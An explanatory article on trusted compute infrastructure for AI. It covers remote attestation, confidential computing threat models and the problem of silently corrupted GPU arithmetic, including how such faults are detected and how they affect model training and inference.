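# Trusted compute infrastructure for AI: correct hardware, authentic data and attestation

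## What must hold before an AI computation can be trusted

Trusted compute infrastructure is the hardware, software and record-keeping that let someone rely on a computation that ran on a machine outside their control. It matters for AI because most users of a model do not own the computers that run it. Anyone who draws a conclusion about how a model behaves, whether from a safety test or a customer's complaint, assumes that the chips calculated correctly, that the machine loaded the intended program and model, and that the data matched its description.

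Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a language model in another company's data centre and asks for a summary of each patient's history. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic for such services, distinguishes the data owner (here the hospital), the model owner and the service provider whose computers run the model. The model owner's main asset is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. Encryption can protect the records on the network and on disk, but the processor needs both records and weights unencrypted to multiply them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, was still too slow for AI models when the paper was written. The records are therefore unencrypted on the provider's machine during the computation, and nobody at the hospital can see what happens to them there.

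The hospital is making at least six assumptions, probably without having written any of them down.

| The hospital assumes that | How it fails | What evidence could support it | Whom the hospital must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chip is genuine | A counterfeit or altered part enters the supply chain | A message signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip | The manufacturer, which must certify only its own chips and keep its keys secret |
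| the chip computes correctly | A defect or wear yields a wrong number and no error signal (silent data corruption) | Chip tests, a second run on other hardware, a mathematical check of the result | Whoever ran the tests, or nobody else if the hospital can check the result itself |
| the machine runs the expected firmware and software | An intruder plants code, or the operator leaves an old version with known holes in place | A signed record of what the machine loaded, compared with a list of known good versions | The maker of the chip that signs the record, the publisher of the list, and whoever reviewed the code |
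| the weights are the approved ones | Someone swaps in a cheaper model or edits the file | A fingerprint of the weights file that the model owner has signed | The model owner, and the software that computes the fingerprint |
| the data is authentic | Someone forges a record, or a clerk files a scan under the wrong patient | Signatures made where the data originates, and a history of later changes | The people and instruments that produced the records |
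| the evidence is current | The operator replays a report from before a break-in | A random number from the hospital inside the signed report, and up-to-date lists of withdrawn keys | Whoever checks the report, and whoever maintains those lists |

Every technique leaves something in the last column. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guidance for running models that neither the data centre nor the customer may read, contains a similar table. In that table, the platform operator is trusted to launch the machine properly and keep it available, but not with model keys or decrypted memory. A separate authority decides whether to release those keys, and the other parties have to trust that authority. The hospital then relies on different organisations for narrower things, which is a real gain, though a smaller one than "you need not trust the cloud" suggests.

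Much of the evidence in the third column is also hard for an ordinary customer to get, because it usually requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operator. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on running models a regulator could feasibly demand, found that none of the interfaces through which Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offer models gave customers a way to verify that a model ran inside a TEE, although the underlying hardware was already in production. A hospital using one of these interfaces has to rely on contracts and audits instead of evidence from the machine. Smaller providers do sell this verification. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists NEAR AI Cloud and Tinfoil among the services in production and Microsoft's Azure as a preview.

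### The parts of an AI server

An AI server has one or two central processing units (CPUs), which run the operating system and receive requests, and usually several graphics processing units (GPUs), which do nearly all of a model's arithmetic. Each kind of processor has its own memory. The CPU's memory sits on modules that a technician can pull out of the board. A data-centre GPU normally has its memory inside its own package, and the weights stay there while the model answers questions. Data moves between CPU and GPU over a connection called PCIe, and between NVIDIA GPUs over a faster one called NVLink. Network cards link the server to storage and to other servers. Many of them can write to memory without involving the CPU, so any account of what can access the hospital's data should include them.

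A baseboard management controller is a small computer inside nearly every enterprise server, with its own operating system, network stack and IP address, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws*. Administrators use it to restart or repair a machine remotely, even when the main processor is off.

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls it. The mainboard, GPUs, network cards and management controller all have firmware. It runs before the operating system and remains in place when the operating system is reinstalled, which makes it an attractive place to hide malicious code. The hypervisor runs above the firmware and divides one physical machine into several virtual machines so that different customers can rent parts of it. The driver is the software an operating system uses to control a GPU.

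### Hashes, signatures, certificates and the trusted computing base

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, the "fingerprint" in the table above. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A good hash function makes it infeasible to construct two different files with the same hash, so the hospital can compare 64 characters instead of several hundred gigabytes of weights. In this field, a measurement is a hash of code or configuration, recorded before that code runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the hash function is weak, an attacker could forge the signatures that depend on it.

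A hash does not show who made the file, and an intruder who replaces the weights on a download page can replace the published hash too. Digital signatures address this with a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The model owner hashes the approved weights and signs the hash with its private key. The hospital hashes the file it received and checks the signature with the public key. If even one bit has changed, the check fails. A valid signature therefore supports integrity (nobody changed the file without authorisation) and authenticity (it comes from the claimed source). It does not support freshness, because last year's weights, signed last year, still pass. For evidence about a machine, the usual remedy is a nonce, a random number that the checking party picks for each request. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a design in which the GPU includes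 the nonce in its report before signing, so an attacker cannot reuse an old report for a new request.

The hospital still has to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many hardware-security standards, starts from a device with a built-in key pair and a certificate from its vendor. In practice, certificates form a chain. The manufacturer's root key signs the certificate for a factory key, the factory key signs the certificate for the GPU's key, and the GPU's key signs the report. The hospital checks all three signatures, relying on a root key that it obtained beforehand and that no higher key certifies. A thief who copied any private key in this chain could produce reports that pass these checks.

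The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary rented server, the secrecy of the patient records depends on the processors, their firmware, the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the driver, the model-serving program and, in effect, everyone with an administrator's password. A confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE, removes the host's operating system and the hypervisor from the TCB. However, Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a malicious host can still learn things through side channels (traces such as timing that leak information about a computation), and that software which plugs those leaks may have to go back into the TCB. The TCB also depends on the guarantee. Memory encryption can remove the hypervisor from the TCB for secrecy, but the GPU's multipliers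 remain in the TCB for correctness unless someone checks the answer by other means.

### Accidents and attackers

A stray particle or an intruder can flip a bit in memory. The damage to the model may be the same, but the defences differ because an intruder can adapt to them. A simple checksum catches most random changes to a file, but an attacker who can alter the file can also recompute the checksum, so protecting against attackers requires a signature. People more often forget that signatures and certificates don't protect against a worn-out circuit that produces valid signatures but makes multiplication errors.

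Attackers differ mainly in how much of the machine they can reach. Another tenant, a customer who rents part of the same hardware, starts with the least access. Tenants may run only their own programs, but even that can be enough to damage someone else's model. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack that flips bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000. One flipped bit in the exponent of one weight could ruin a model's accuracy, and in a cloud that shares GPUs, another tenant on the same card could carry out the attack.

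A remote intruder with administrator rights can do far more, because the host's operating system on an unprotected server can read and rewrite every customer's memory. Intruders have many ways to get in. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in August 2026 in management controllers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and others. Its scans found about 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. Two months later, Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reported that an exploit aimed specifically at data centres was circulating for UEFI, the firmware that starts most servers.

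The operator legitimately has the intruder's powers, and also chooses which machine does the work and when it starts. "Operator" here covers a company acting in bad faith, a single employee abusing their access, and a company under orders. Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. Confidential computing, the general name for work inside attested TEEs, exists largely to protect against the operator. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers a commercial service of this type, lists a malicious hypervisor and privileged insiders, including Cohere's own staff, among the attackers the service is meant to stop. The operator can still switch the machine off under every such design, and NVIDIA says that confidential computing does not defend against that.

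Someone with physical access can attach probes to the board or chill memory modules so that they keep their contents after the power is cut. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes TEEs as designed to resist software-level attackers. NVIDIA leaves physical attacks outside its protection, and Cohere counts attacks that need deep physical access as a residual risk. This is a problem for the hospital, because the operator usually controls the building. The TEE protects against the operator's software and staff at a keyboard, but the operator is still responsible for keeping staff who might tamper with the hardware away from the racks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that, for models with dangerous capabilities, a RAND study of weight theft recommends TEEs that also protect against physical attack.

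The manufacturer must be trusted more than any other party, because it designs the chip, writes much of its firmware and holds the root key. If it were dishonest, or if someone had broken into it, every signature would still pass verification. Outsiders can inspect little of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) could instrument the GPU kernel module, the only open-source component, but for some of the rest it offered what it called well-reasoned speculation. A hospital has some reassurance when the manufacturer and operator are separate companies, because they would have to collude to deceive it. It loses that reassurance when a cloud provider makes its own chips, which the Trusted Computing Group points out is increasingly common.

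### What attestation covers

Most of the signed evidence about machines comes from remote attestation, in which a machine sends a distant party a signed record of its identity and the software it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines it narrowly, as a hardware-signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, with a chain to the manufacturer's root of trust. *Beyond Training* uses a wider definition, under which the enclave also attests the integrity of the computation it performs. This could be misread as a guarantee that the results are correct. TEE hardware of the kind in the Blackwell study can detect outside tampering with protected memory, and in that sense it guards the computation's integrity, but it does not check whether the arithmetic is right.

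The narrow definition is safer to reason from, but it leaves much open. A measurement from launch can go out of date. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium, a firmware-security company that demonstrated tampering with a model through its infrastructure in October 2026, using the term "integrity gap" for the difference between what a machine loaded and what is now producing answers. A matching hash also doesn't mean the software is good. Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit, and NVIDIA says its design does not prevent an application from logging the customer's data.

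Attestation also does not establish that the hardware computes correctly or that the input data is true. Suppose the hospital's request runs on a GPU with one faulty multiplier, and a clerk has attached another patient's blood results to the file. The chip is genuine, the firmware is current, the weights match the approved hash and the nonce is fresh. The summary is still wrong for two reasons, and the attestation report has no field in which either error could appear.

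## How defective chips corrupt training and inference

When a GPU multiplies wrongly and reports no fault, the program continues with the wrong number. This is called silent data corruption (SDC). Most hardware faults are easier to deal with because they stop something, so engineers know they have something to fix. A dead GPU drops out of the cluster, and a garbled memory address usually crashes the program.

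### Why chips compute wrongly

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent defects to flaws that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's working life, and wear. Wear occurs as current and heat slowly change the transistors and the metal wiring between them.

A defect can hold a wire at 0 or 1 permanently, so that the same calculation goes wrong in the same way every time. A defect can also just slow a circuit down. At each tick of its clock, a chip stores whatever values its circuits have reached. Designers leave a timing margin, a little spare time between the arrival of the slowest signal and the tick. Once a defect has used up that margin, a signal sometimes arrives late and the chip stores the wrong value. Temperature, voltage and clock speed all affect whether a signal arrives in time, so a GPU can fail under a heavy training load and pass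 its tests afterwards.

Radiation can also flip a bit in a chip without defects. Meta (2025) puts these "soft errors" at about one fault per million devices and silent data corruption in AI accelerators at about one per thousand. It gives no time period for either figure, but the gap is wide enough to make defects the larger worry for chips on the ground.

Data-centre GPUs have error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores a few check bits alongside the data. The common kind repairs one flipped bit in a word and detects two. But suppose a faulty multiplier computes 7 × 8 and gets 58, which differs from 56 by one bit. The memory receives 58, generates correct check bits for 58, and later returns 58 unchanged. ECC checks whether data changed in memory, so it can't detect that the number was already wrong when it arrived. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption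 as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, add that ECC misses errors on unprotected connections and can miss three or more flipped bits in stored data.

### What one flipped bit does

A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) has one sign bit, five exponent bits that set its scale, and ten fraction bits that set its precise value. In this format, 0.5 is 0 01110 0000000000. The exponent bits encode 14, and subtracting the format's fixed offset of 15 gives an exponent of −1, so the value is 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 14 into 30, which changes the number from 0.5 to 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

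| Bit that flips in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

The bfloat16 format, common in training, has eight exponent bits, and there the same accident turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, measured how often such flips affect a model's output. They flipped bits in the instructions of an NVIDIA A100 while it ran six small language models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. One flip turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the top exponent bit of 32-bit values changed the output without warning in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. Most of the top-bit flips caused no silent error, because some crashed the program and later calculations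 absorbed others.

Real defects corrupt values in more complicated ways than a single bit flip. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in a data-centre GPU by fixing individual wires at 0 or 1 in a circuit-level model. They ran 63 small programs on the model, which took more than three million simulator hours. About 51% of the corrupted values were zeros, 48% were other ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the marker a processor writes for results such as 0/0). Where bits flipped, several usually flipped together, and the exponent bits were the least affected.

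The worst flips are therefore among the rarest, at least for permanent defects. Many training programs look for corruption by checking for NaN and infinity, so they catch about one corrupted value in a hundred. The check may catch a larger share of faults, because a single fault often corrupts many values at once.

### The odds in a large cluster

The best public count of defective processors is for CPUs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested more than a million CPUs at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months and found that 361 per million caused silent data corruption (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023).

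If each chip is defective with probability p, independently of the others, a cluster of N chips contains at least one defective chip with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With the Alibaba rate of p = 0.000361 and N = 10,000, this probability is about 97%, and the expected number of defective chips is 3.6. The Alibaba rate is an older CPU figure, used here only as an illustration because no comparable count exists for current GPUs.

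The chance of having a bad chip depends heavily on which chips one counts. Alibaba caught about 90% of its bad CPUs before they entered service, and only 35 per million turned up in later routine tests. At that lower rate, the chance that a group of 10,000 chips contains at least one bad chip drops to 29%. At Meta's rate of one in a thousand, the chance is above 99.99%, although a single server with eight GPUs would still have less than a 1% chance of containing one. These calculations also assume that defects are independent, but chips from one production batch may share a flaw.

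Reports from large training runs fit the higher estimates better. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites the two well-known ones. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to SDC in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. Google estimated an SDC event every week or two while training Gemini. Both companies could count only the events they detected. *Silent data corruption*, a page of technical notes, points out that Google did not explain exactly how it detects these events, or whether it catches errors in the low-order bits.

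### Twenty-three defective GPUs

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 23 GPUs with confirmed silent data corruption (SDC) from ByteDance's training clusters. Ten had failed numerical checks in offline stress tests that used real training workloads. The other thirteen were found when a training job crashed or behaved oddly.

The crashes looked like software bugs. In one case, the GPU made a mistake when assigning tokens (word fragments) to different parts of a model. The program stopped a few lines later with an error about mismatched array sizes, though the code there was correct. Engineers who see this look for a software bug, sometimes for weeks, and suspect the hardware only after running out of other explanations.

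In another case, the loss suddenly shot up. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text, and it should fall as the model learns. Engineers started ten runs on the same cluster from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Runs 1 and 2 spiked, runs 3 and 4 were normal, and runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked at completely different steps. A bug in the code would usually cause failures at a consistent point, so the engineers took the affected nodes offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective. Without that confirmation, the pattern would have been weaker evidence of a hardware fault, because ordinary training is not exactly repeatable either.

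Burn-in, the testing before deployment, caught only 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% around one year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to ageing, and the GPU vendor's analysis points to resistance that drifts under sustained electrical stress. A GPU's error rate usually rose after its first errors, which supports the ageing account. But the dates record when someone first saw an error, and a rare fault could have been present for months before that. The sample is also small, since 40% of 23 GPUs is about nine. Still, Alibaba's tests before production found nine in ten of its defective CPUs, and the contrast suggests that operators need to keep testing GPUs after deployment.

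The errors came from many parts of the chip. Four GPUs first failed in ordinary matrix multiplication, four in a routine for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks), and three in attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. The other twelve first failed in six other kinds of routine.

The team then tested the four matrix-multiplication cases in different number formats. Three failed in 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU's general-purpose cores, three failed in 64-bit, and two failed in both. All four computed correctly in the two 16-bit formats, FP16 and bfloat16. Wider arithmetic units need more transistors, so they have more places where a defect can occur. A burn-in test that multiplied only 16-bit matrices would have passed all four chips.

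The input values also mattered. Of the three GPUs the team studied closely, one made errors in 32-bit calculations only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and its errors were smaller than a thousandth. Another got every 64-bit multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal to do it.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often each GPU failed by replaying the exact workload that had triggered the alarm and counting the replays with a wrong result. The failure rates ranged from 100% down to 10⁻⁶%, or one replay in a hundred million. Generic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, so ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, replays the production workload instead. The GPUs' own monitoring did not help identify the defective chips, because clock speeds, temperatures and hardware error registers looked the same as on healthy chips, and ECC error counts showed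 no relation to the corruption.

### What the errors do to a model in training

In each training step, the model makes predictions in a forward pass, and a backward pass then computes gradients, which indicate the direction each weight should move to reduce the loss. An optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. Tyagi and colleagues point out that the program uses a corrupted value from the forward pass and then discards it, whereas a corrupted weight gradient goes directly into the model. In a large cluster, the GPUs combine their gradients before each update, so one bad GPU can alter every copy of the model.

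Ma and colleagues, from Harvard and Amazon Web Services, took 15 servers that had failed Amazon's production tests because of SDC, paired each with a healthy server, and ran the same training on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every instruction, so healthy servers produced bit-identical results and any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

To see individual errors, the researchers trained a 16-layer model with the layer width of Llama 3 8B. After each block of calculation, they overwrote the defective server's results with the correct ones so that errors could not accumulate. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this setting. On the worst server, Node 11, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong. The researchers then let errors accumulate within a single step of a 32-layer model. The noise in the gradient never exceeded 5.1%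 of the gradient's true size.

When errors built up over a whole pre-training run, the loss curves on all 15 defective servers were nearly identical to the healthy one, so an engineer watching only the loss would not have noticed a problem. But the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy server. Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450 and then drifted quickly.

Such drift may be harmless, since changing the random order of the training data also leads to different weights. The team tested this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an existing model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most servers, but not on Node 6, the accuracy stayed close to the healthy result, and the answers differed no more than they did after a change of random order.

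| Server | Wrong values in attention, forward pass | CosmosQA accuracy | MathQA accuracy | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 90.8% | 37.2% | 83.8% |
| Healthy, different random order | none | 89.5% | 38.8% | 86.3% |
| Node 11 | 2.9% | 90.6% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Node 6 | about 2 in a billion | 0% | 36.9% | 84.7% |

Node 6 had a loss spike near the end of its run on CosmosQA, and the finished model got every question wrong. Nodes 4 and 7 had spikes earlier in their runs, and training recovered. The error rates in the table come from the separate pre-training test, so they may not match the rates during fine-tuning. Even so, the server with the most errors produced a good model, while one with very few errors produced a useless one. *TrainSDC* (2026) similarly reports that the largest immediate disturbance is not necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade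 while others bias later updates.

Follow-up experiments at Amazon Web Services tested how two optimizer settings affect the harm that defective servers do to training. The researchers trained a 24-layer model for 5,000 steps on 12 defective servers, varying the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and β₂, which controls how long the optimizer remembers the size of past gradients. With cautious settings, no server's final loss was more than 0.5% above the loss on healthy hardware. With a learning rate ten times higher, five servers exceeded that margin and training on one broke down completely. With β₂ raised from 0.95 to 0.999, six exceeded it. The high learning rate also gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware, so the settings that work best on healthy chips can make a run more vulnerable to defective ones.

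The damage also depended on when in training the defective server was used. When training with the high learning rate resumed from a healthy checkpoint, after the unstable early phase, the worst server finished within 0.05% of the healthy loss. Another server trained the default model without any error but produced NaN values with a model whose layers were more than twice as wide, perhaps because the larger calculations put more load on the chip. Skipping the steps that contained NaN did not save the run, and no limit on individual gradient values prevented the NaN values. In the other experiments, such limits narrowed the gap between healthy and defective servers, but they often made training on healthy servers somewhat worse.

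Both sets of experiments ran the whole training job on one defective server. This makes errors easier to see than in a cluster where one GPU in thousands is defective, but it cannot show how an error spreads across machines. Meta, which runs such clusters, is more pessimistic and considers training's natural resilience inadequate in most realistic scenarios.

### Injected faults and a detector

Defective hardware is rare and its faults are intermittent, so some researchers use software to inject errors on healthy chips. They then know exactly where and when each error occurred, though the experiment is somewhat less realistic. Altenbernd and colleagues at TU Berlin flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions while training models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU.

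In the 60-million-parameter model, only faults in exponent bits measurably affected the loss. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief spikes, while faults in the backward pass did lasting harm. The harm also depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, and 4.33 with faults in one out of a hundred. The team saw no difference from the fault-free run when faults occurred in one step out of a thousand.

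They also found that a fault can cause gradient clipping, a standard safeguard, to discard a whole step's gradient. When the gradient's overall size, the norm, exceeds a limit, clipping multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the norm. If a fault makes the norm infinite, that factor becomes zero. Losing the gradient this way could waste the work of thousands of GPUs in a cluster, although the team did not test that case.

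Their detector watches the weight updates. At each step it computes the root-mean-square size of the updates in each group of weights and takes the largest, R. It raises an alarm when

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average change during the warm-up phase at the start of training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping, and α sets the sensitivity. The rise in the norm lowers the threshold, so a jump in both quantities together triggers the alarm most easily. An infinite or NaN norm triggers it automatically. The program then repeats the step.

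The team trained each model for 10,000 steps. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted up to five steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest, which is equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 steps of training. Using the detector and repeating steps returned all three models to their fault-free loss, and made each step at most about 1% longer.

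These results are encouraging for large, intermittent errors, the only kind the experiment tested. The team chose exponent bits that do substantial damage and switched the faults off during the repeated step, whereas a permanently stuck circuit might well produce the same error again. Also, if the gradient norm does not rise, ΔG is zero and the formula's threshold becomes infinite, so the slow drift that Ma and colleagues saw on most of their defective servers could go unnoticed.

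### Why inference is harder to watch

During inference, when a finished model answers requests, an arithmetic error does not change the weights, and its effects normally end with the answer. But engineers lack most of the tools they use to find errors in training. They have no loss curve, because nobody knows the correct answer to a new request, and they usually have no checkpoint from which to replay the same calculation on the same chip.

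*Silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026), a blog post, describes a typical complaint. A user reports a strange answer. An engineer reruns the prompt, gets a good answer and closes the ticket, but the rerun went to a different GPU in a different batch of requests. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a different answer the second time doesn't seem suspicious. Even without that randomness, a change in the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the rounding, and therefore the answer.

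A defective GPU could also produce errors that look plausible. Chai and colleagues found that a single flipped bit caused a crash or a changed output in 22% of runs on average. The most vulnerable component was the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next word. An error there can replace one plausible word with another, which in the hospital's patient summaries might mean naming the wrong drug.

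Meta says one faulty device can affect thousands of users, and that tracing small deviations takes extensive debugging, during which the affected cluster is out of use. Average accuracy scores also hide faulty devices. Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs, one of which answers every request wrongly, and spreads an accuracy test evenly over all of them. The score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which no one would notice. But if a hospital's requests for patient summaries all went to that GPU, every summary would be wrong.

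## Finding and containing hardware errors

Engineers can catch a defective chip at the factory, during routine tests in the data centre, while it runs a real job, or afterwards, by tracing a bad result back to it. The early checks take little effort, but they cover few of the calculations the chip will later perform. Checking during or after a real job covers the calculations that matter, but the chip may have corrupted some results before engineers catch it.

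### Before a chip enters service

Manufacturers test chips in two main ways. In a scan test, the tester links the chip's internal storage cells into chains, shifts in a pattern of 0s and 1s, runs the circuits briefly and compares the output with the correct pattern. A system-level test runs ordinary programs and checks their output. Burn-in adds heat and extra voltage to make weak parts fail early. Factories often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google. To find the remaining defects, data centres use system-level tests that can last hours.

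Google estimates that about 5,000 chips per million prove defective after passing the factory's tests, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, and the newer platforms were not clearly better. For one widely deployed platform, Google recorded how it found the defective machines, including those whose errors were not silent.

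| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the data centre before any real work | 12% | A few days of machine time |
| Later tests, in spare moments or while a machine is out of service | 29% | Downtime, if operators must clear the machine of work |
| Crash records and other suspicious events | 49% | Investigation, because software bugs also cause crashes |
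| Checks that programmers built into important services | 10% | A large programming effort |

When Google sent selected chips back to their manufacturers, the manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of cases, which limits what they can learn from these failures.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* reports an industry belief that about 80% of silent errors come from chips that left the factory defective. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of ByteDance's GPU failures to ageing. Both accounts may be partly right, since a transistor can be marginal at the factory and start failing only after months of heavy use.

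### Testing the fleet

Meta (2022) described two testing programmes for its CPUs. Fleetscanner runs tests lasting minutes while a machine is out of production for maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade. Ripple runs tests lasting a few hundred milliseconds alongside the machine's normal work. Both could detect about 70% of the faults, which Ripple found in 15 days and Fleetscanner in about six months. Only Fleetscanner's longer tests found another 23%, and only Ripple's tests, which repeat many times with new data, found the other 7%. By then, Fleetscanner had used about 127 machine-years of testing time and Ripple about three.

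At that time, Fleetscanner tested each machine about every 180 days. Meta has since shortened the cycle to between 45 and 60 days, which it still considers too slow for some faults.

Meta's third mechanism, Hardware Sentinel, analyses the error events that applications trigger in the operating system, rather than running tests, and looks for clusters on one processor core. Meta says it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%, but does not explain what that percentage measures. Google uses a similar rule for CPUs. It suspects a core that accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes in 30 days, with at least five crashes in three or more functions. A software bug would more likely crash the same function on many cores. Over 70% of the cores that Google flagged this way caused silent corruption, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

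These methods work less well on GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that Hardware Sentinel's approach identified only 17.5% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. GPU-Burn, a common stress test, caught 20%, and the hardware diagnostic tools caught 30%. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose a fault, did best among the offline tests, catching 37.5%.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another ByteDance team ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines known to be faulty. The tests took hours and caught two. All eight machines had passed strict stress tests before entering service, so their faults were harder than most for this kind of test to find. ByteDance had measured a detection rate of about 70% with an earlier system.

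Scan tests can also run in the data centre. Mitra and colleagues describe a design that stores the test patterns in memory beside the chip. It increases chip area and power use by about 1% each and reduces performance by about 3%. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built versions of this design. Nobody yet knows which patterns, voltages and temperatures would expose the defects that factory tests missed.

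Detecting a rare fault can take many repeated tests. If a fault appears with probability p in each run, n independent runs reveal it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of detection, n must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 replays therefore needs about 30,000 replays. At one second each, that is a little over eight hours on one GPU. Stopping after 10,000 replays would leave a 37% chance of missing the fault.

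ByteDance's rarest fault appeared once in 100 million replays. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 300 million replays, or nine and a half years at one second each. If a test never uses the inputs that trigger a fault, repeating it won't reveal the fault.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Engineers can also check the real calculation as it happens. Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and in 1984 Huang and Abraham introduced a way to check it with little extra computation (Khosla, *Calibrating the Checksum*, 2026). Their method, algorithm-based fault tolerance, calculates the same totals in two ways and compares them.

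The product of A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]] is [[19,22],[43,50]], where 19, for example, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which should be the row sums of the product. The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying these by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which should be the product's column sums.

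Now suppose a faulty circuit turns the 43 into 47.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | **47** | 50 | **97** | 93 |
| Actual column sum | **66** | 72 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 1 are both too high by 4. The wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 4 restores the 43.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) uses a variant that locates the error from the rows alone. It adds a second sum for each row, which multiplies the first column's value by 1, the second's by 2 and so on. For the corrupted row this gives 47 + 2 × 50 = 147 instead of 143. Dividing this sum's error of 4 by the plain sum's error, also 4, gives 1, the number of the corrupted column. This works only if the row has a single error. Permanent defects often corrupt many values at once, so the check is safer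 for detecting errors than for repairing them.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the extra sums add less than 0.1% to the number of operations in the multiplication. The slowdown is larger, partly because the chip also has to move the data. Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 12% on Ascend AI chips. The checksum also cannot detect earlier errors. If A or B is already wrong, the chip multiplies the wrong numbers correctly and all the sums agree.

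### Rounding and the order of addition

The example above uses whole numbers, but models use floating-point numbers. The chip has to round these, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, FP16 has ten fraction bits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding a second 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 2,048 gives 2,050.

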